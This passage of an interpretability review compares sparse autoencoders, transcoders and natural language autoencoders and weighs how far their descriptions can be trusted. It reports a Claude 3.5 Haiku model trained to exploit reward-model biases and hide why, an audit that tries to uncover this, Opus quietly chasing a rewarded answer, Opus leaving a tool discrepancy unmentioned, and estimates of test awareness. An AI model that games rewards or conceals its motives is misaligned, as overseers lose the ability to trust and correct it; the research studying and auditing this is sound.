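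The design of the tests raises the scores of random dictionaries. Probing picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, some of which will match the concept by chance. RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to edit, so the mask can make up for a poor dictionary.

RAVEL is also not very informative at the other layers the researchers tested, where every autoencoder, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, for a score of 0.5.

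Reconstruction error was the most reliable way to distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one, but it didn't reliably distinguish a trained language model from a random one. It measures how well an autoencoder fits a set of activations, whether or not the network that produced them was trained.

### Written descriptions that start out false

Tests on random networks show what a decoder finds when the network has learned nothing. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested what happens when a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained on wrong descriptions from the start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

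In the mildest experiment, the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every summary. The verbalizer learned to end its descriptions with this sentence, but dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 steps of joint training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up some of the 150 allowed tokens without helping the reconstructor.

The researchers then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into each summary, for instance by comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps of joint training and 0.6% after 200. So joint training can remove irrelevant material that the warm start introduced, even when it is mixed with useful material.

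It did not remove false statements. In the main experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each NLA, and compared the results with those for a normally trained NLA.

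| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended with nearly the same FVE as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Joint training made its claims only slightly more accurate. This is an example of the problem Šekrst and Geld describe, in which a description identifies an activation without being true of it.

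The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true details may be enough to reconstruct most of the activation. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to write only false statements. The NLA trained to describe only the last token also did almost as well as the normal one, with an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims relate to the text in a consistent way, which the reconstructor learns to decode. If texts about Latin American crafts regularly led to claims about Portuguese ones, the false claims would still indicate the text's topic.

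If the reconstructor relies mostly on the true details, a reader could learn to trust only the part about the last token. If it decodes information from the false claims, a reader would need to know how it does so. The experiment can't show how much the true details and the false claims each contribute, and it covers one small model trained on a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61.

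A description that contains false claims can still be useful. Lek and colleagues tested this by giving a judge a question about a text, along with either the text's own description or the description of a very similar text with a different answer. For example, Alice might lend Bob a book in one text, and Bob might lend Alice a book in the other. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer 1.8–3 times as much probability with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred steps of joint training, this ratio rose to 3.3–11. Unsupported claims also increased in these runs, so the descriptions became more specific but less reliable.

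NLAs also did well on a control that tests whether they only repeat words from the input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* combines the activations of three words in an analogy to make a vector that should represent a fourth, as one might combine "king", "man" and "woman" to make "queen". At the most informative position, 80–87% of descriptions contained the fourth word, more than contained any of the three input words. The researchers also described the third word's activation alone, and concluded that the fourth word came from the combined vector. But the verbalizer may have completed some of the analogies itself.

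### Missing controls and the choice of decoder

There seem to be no published tests of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on random networks. The closest is a control in a study of interventions on CLT latents. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) intervenes on groups of latents that share a concept, and compares each group with random latents from outside all such groups, matching the number of latents in each layer. This tests whether the concept labels matter, but not whether the CLT describes something the model has learned.

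*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that its frozen versions could also be built for transcoders, but it doesn't test them. *Sparse Transformer* gives a reason to expect transcoders to do better than autoencoders: a transcoder has to reproduce what an MLP does across many inputs, so it has less freedom to use directions that merely fit the activations. That argument is based on a small model with known features, and a transcoder could also reproduce a random MLP. A good reconstruction of a random network would therefore show how much of a CLT's usual score requires no learning by the network, though it wouldn't mean that the CLT had failed.

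Polynomial decoders also seem to lack such tests. One would be especially useful for PolySAE, whose latents tracked labelled concepts better than ordinary ones did. If PolySAE had the same advantage on a random network, the advantage would probably come from patterns in the text rather than from how trained models combine concepts.

Nobody has run the same control on both linear and expressive decoders, so the results can't be used to rank them, but they do reveal different weaknesses. A sparse autoencoder doesn't use its labels in reconstruction. Swapping the labels for "tennis" and "French text" would leave the FVE unchanged, so researchers have to test labels separately. An NLA does reconstruct the activation from its words, but the false warm start shows that a good reconstruction is very weak evidence that those words are true, at least for a small model.

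Random networks are an especially important control for expressive decoders, because these decoders can do more of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps could match an algorithm to language models even when the models' weights were random. A similar test of an NLA could use trained language models as the verbalizer and reconstructor, and a random network as the target. The random network's activations would still show which token it was reading, so the verbalizer might learn to describe the text and reach a high FVE even though the target had learned nothing.

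## Interventions and audits

An intervention, such as replacing the "Texas" latent with one for California, is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction because it tests a description against the model's behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change as predicted, the description is probably wrong. Šekrst and Geld point out that the answer comes from the original model even when the latent comes from a transcoder, so the test is partly independent of the decoder.

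A successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction the researcher changed. Suppose an activation is (x, y), and the model continues in French if x + y is at least 1. On real text, x is 1 for French and 0 for English, while y is always 0. Adding (0, 1) to an English activation makes the model switch to French, even though y carries no information on real text. Deleting a direction is a stricter test than adding one. In this example, deleting y from real activations would change nothing, because y is already 0.

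### Testing the predictions of attribution graphs

If an attribution graph shows one latent contributing strongly to another, suppressing the first should weaken the second. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions by changing latents in the original model.

A cross-layer latent writes to many layers, so adding its direction at every layer could count its effect twice, since the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. To avoid this, the researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold them at those values. MLPs after that range respond as usual. The researchers keep attention patterns as they were on the unaltered prompt, so the tests miss any effect that depends on changing them.

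In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for the 6 in 36, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, reversing the latents for the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, as expected from the graph, but the explanation of the last digit fit only the first result.

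In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each latent in the graphs one at a time and measured how much later latents changed. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. Influence scores have no sign, so this test didn't check whether a latent raised or lowered the others.

The method also nearly guarantees that some predictions hold. Suppose latent A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. With attention fixed, suppressing A changes B's input by nearly the amount the edge between them predicts, so only the effects on C and on the word really test the graph.

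Ameisen and colleagues also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the resulting shifts in their activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 means the error can't be below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of it came from the direction of the shift rather than its size. Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the errors in size could become very large. The researchers suspect that normalization causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change, whereas the local model keeps dividing by the values from the unaltered run.

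Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had lower reconstruction error, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these shifts and also worse at predicting their size. This is direct evidence that a model can reconstruct activations better while describing the computation less faithfully. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster in later layers.

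The researchers' case studies were more successful because they tested coarser predictions. They usually changed a group of latents together, tried several ranges of layers, used the one with the largest effect, and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Setting latents to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. They think this was necessary because the latents capture only part of each mechanism. That explanation is plausible, but a latent is never negative on real text, so a strongly negative value could change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, like the second coordinate in the French example.

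### Latents that predict errors

A latent can predict what a model will do without causing it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder latents that predict wrong answers also cause them. They gave Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Each question appeared in three formats, with the answers in several orders.

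A classifier trained on latents at the last token of the prompt predicted errors moderately well. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, it gave the wrong one the higher error score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some latents predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as being active whenever the correct answer is labelled A. The researchers therefore scored each latent on how much its activity depended on the answer's letter, the format, the order of the answers and surface properties of the text. In their main analysis, 2,205 of 81,304 candidates passed this and other filters. They chose 55 of these for intervention, partly by checking whether a latent's direction pointed towards the right or the wrong answer.

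The researchers then set each latent to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. The margin in the table is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. For comparison, they adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding latents linked to false answers.

| Latents | Where changed | Interventions | Average size of margin change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
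|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | Question or options | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected | Last token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random | Last token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| HalluSAE | Last token | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

Changing the selected latents in the question and the options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. The difference is statistically reliable, but the same interventions made about as many right answers wrong as they made wrong answers right. The direction of a latent's effect also wasn't stable when the researchers changed the format or the order of the answers. At the last token, changing the selected latents affected the margin less than changing random ones.

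HalluSAE's latents changed the margin about seven times as much as random latents, but they didn't correct detectably more answers. In 95.5% of cases they failed the researchers' test for uninteresting patterns. They were also active far more often than the random latents, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, a latent can predict errors and strongly influence the output without causing those errors.

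The results show that a latent's success at predicting errors is poor evidence that it causes them. Autoencoders may still capture the causes of errors, since changing one latent at a time can fail to reveal them. Suppressing a latent won't supply an answer the model never learned, and an error that depends on dozens of latents may hardly respond to a change in one.

### Editing a written description

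With a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a researcher can intervene by changing words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, which Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". In the description of the activation at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the real activation h:

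h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original.

Using the difference has two advantages. Errors that the two reconstructions share cancel out, and anything the description omitted is still present in h.

When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

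Direct patching is a stricter test because the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the right length, completely replaces the activation. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the reconstruction. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, patching reliably produced "mouse" when they used an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than from the method. Still, at the layer studied, the description couldn't replace the activation even on the task it seemed to explain.

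The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although it always gave an odd one when this prompt was absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and steered with the average difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

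This is better evidence that the description captured something Opus used, because the edit didn't name the desired answer. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and other small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. It could instead represent the task instructions, or a tendency to give a particular kind of answer. The model might also respond to the added vector as if the prompt also said that even numbers are penalized.

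### Predicting behaviour and finding its causes

A description that explains a model's choice should also help predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the marked wrong answer, they tested it again without that mark. They then compared cases where Qwen switched to the correct answer with cases where it gave the same wrong answer. A judge was asked to use the NLA's description of the last mark to tell the two kinds of case apart.

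Scores rose during the first 100 steps of joint training, but neither more training nor any of the researchers' improvements to the NLA raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which NLAs and other tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances, in which case a better decoder wouldn't help.

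NLAs have been more useful for suggesting causes that researchers can check with other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before Opus switched to it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They searched the training data and found such examples. This confirms a specific prediction with evidence that didn't come from the NLA, though it doesn't prove that these examples caused the behaviour.

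In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, an "ends in 91" latent from before the tool call outweighed an "ends in 92" latent from the tool's result.

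### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help auditors find a motive that researchers had planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's training data included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from a preference for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

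The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, in some runs, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a fixed rubric that the researchers had adjusted to match their own judgments of 22 reports.

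According to Anthropic, auditors without access to training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its odd behaviours, then found an NLA description that linked it to known reward-model biases. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

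NLAs also improved success rates when auditors could search all the training data, but gave no benefit when auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Auditors with only the pretraining data could find those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", so an NLA was a distraction. Auditors with all the data did worse because they tended to look for the cause in later stages of training.

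Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. The autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The researchers had trained it on general text that didn't include the invented documents. An autoencoder trained on those documents did help in an earlier audit of the same model. The failure is therefore better evidence about which concepts appeared in the autoencoder's training data than about the limits of a weighted sum.

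The comparison also gave the NLA an advantage. Its training data didn't contain the invented documents either, but its verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the audited model, which had learned about the Oxford study. The verbalizer sometimes named the study, but it may have drawn this from its weights rather than from the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* shows that this can happen with other verbalizers. Its researchers trained one model on biographies of invented people, then gave its activations to a second model and asked about those people. The second model never answered correctly if it hadn't seen the biographies. In a later experiment, only the second model had learned the facts, so the activations couldn't have contained the answers. One method still averaged 27% correct across six kinds of question, compared with 24% when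 both models had learned the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of both scores, but the activations evidently added little.

The verbalizer's weights alone can't explain the NLA's success. The successful NLA used activations from just before the middle of the audited model. NLAs for a later layer were also initialized from the audited model, but their outputs described individual biases and never reward-model bias. The activation therefore seems to provide at least a cue. The cue might be as vague as "this behaviour exploits a known flaw", with the verbalizer's weights supplying the name of the study. One test would be to give the same NLA activations from an ordinary version of Haiku. If its output still included the study, the activations wouldn't be the source.

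NLAs can sometimes recover a secret without having been trained on it. The NLA that revealed secret words in Bazzani and Mossing's tests was initialized from ordinary Qwen3-8B, so its weights contained nothing about which word was secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that describing the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's recovered the word in most cases. But the secrets were ordinary words that the verbalizer had already seen in training. Describing a fictional study absent from its training data would be much harder.

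An auditor can use information from either the activation or the verbalizer's weights, because the weights came from the audited model and are also evidence of what it learned. But if the details came from the weights, the audit shows that NLA training can draw out a model's knowledge, not that the NLA read those details from an activation.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld divide descriptions into an identifying part, which picks out the activation, and a characterizing part, which describes its role. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its description includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, that claim does not improve the reconstruction score. A false claim, such as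 that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only by changing the reconstructed vector.

Šekrst and Geld find little evidence in the NLA paper that reconstruction rewards true explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, but all the claims were about the text, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model was doing. The edits to "rabbit" and "reward" changed the model's behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that those words identify an influential region of activation space. Researchers learned about the region's role from steering, not from the reconstruction score.

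They also object to the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. This works for ordinary behaviour, such as the answers in Russian. But auditors most want to detect hidden objectives and deception, and researchers know the truth about these only when they have planted them. Awareness of being tested is similarly hard to confirm, because nobody can directly check what the model believes. NLA descriptions suggest that Opus 4.6 is aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

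The hidden-objective audit answers part of this criticism but leaves the main argument intact. The characterizing claim "The model is exploiting known reward-model biases" was true, so NLAs can produce true explanations, and auditors can use them to find a motive that other tools missed. But the graders knew the claim was true because researchers had planted the motive. An auditor of a normal model would have to choose among many fluent explanations, and the reconstruction score wouldn't show which to believe.

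Interventions, however, don't require a planted truth, and Šekrst and Geld propose using them to check individual explanations. A researcher would edit the characterizing part of a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that part, which should be marked as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld also recommend reporting the two parts separately, along with the error rate for claims that can be checked against the text. They treat this rate as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing, which are harder to check.

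Such checks would be more informative if they distinguished between rival explanations. For example, the vector that changed "reward" to "penalty" might reverse how Opus treats the reward, or it might only promote odd numbers. A researcher could add the same vector when the system prompt rewards odd numbers and the user asks for an even one. Even answers should become more common if the vector reverses the effect of the reward, but not if it only promotes odd numbers. Neither result would show whether the state is a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions, since both of these explanations predict more even answers.
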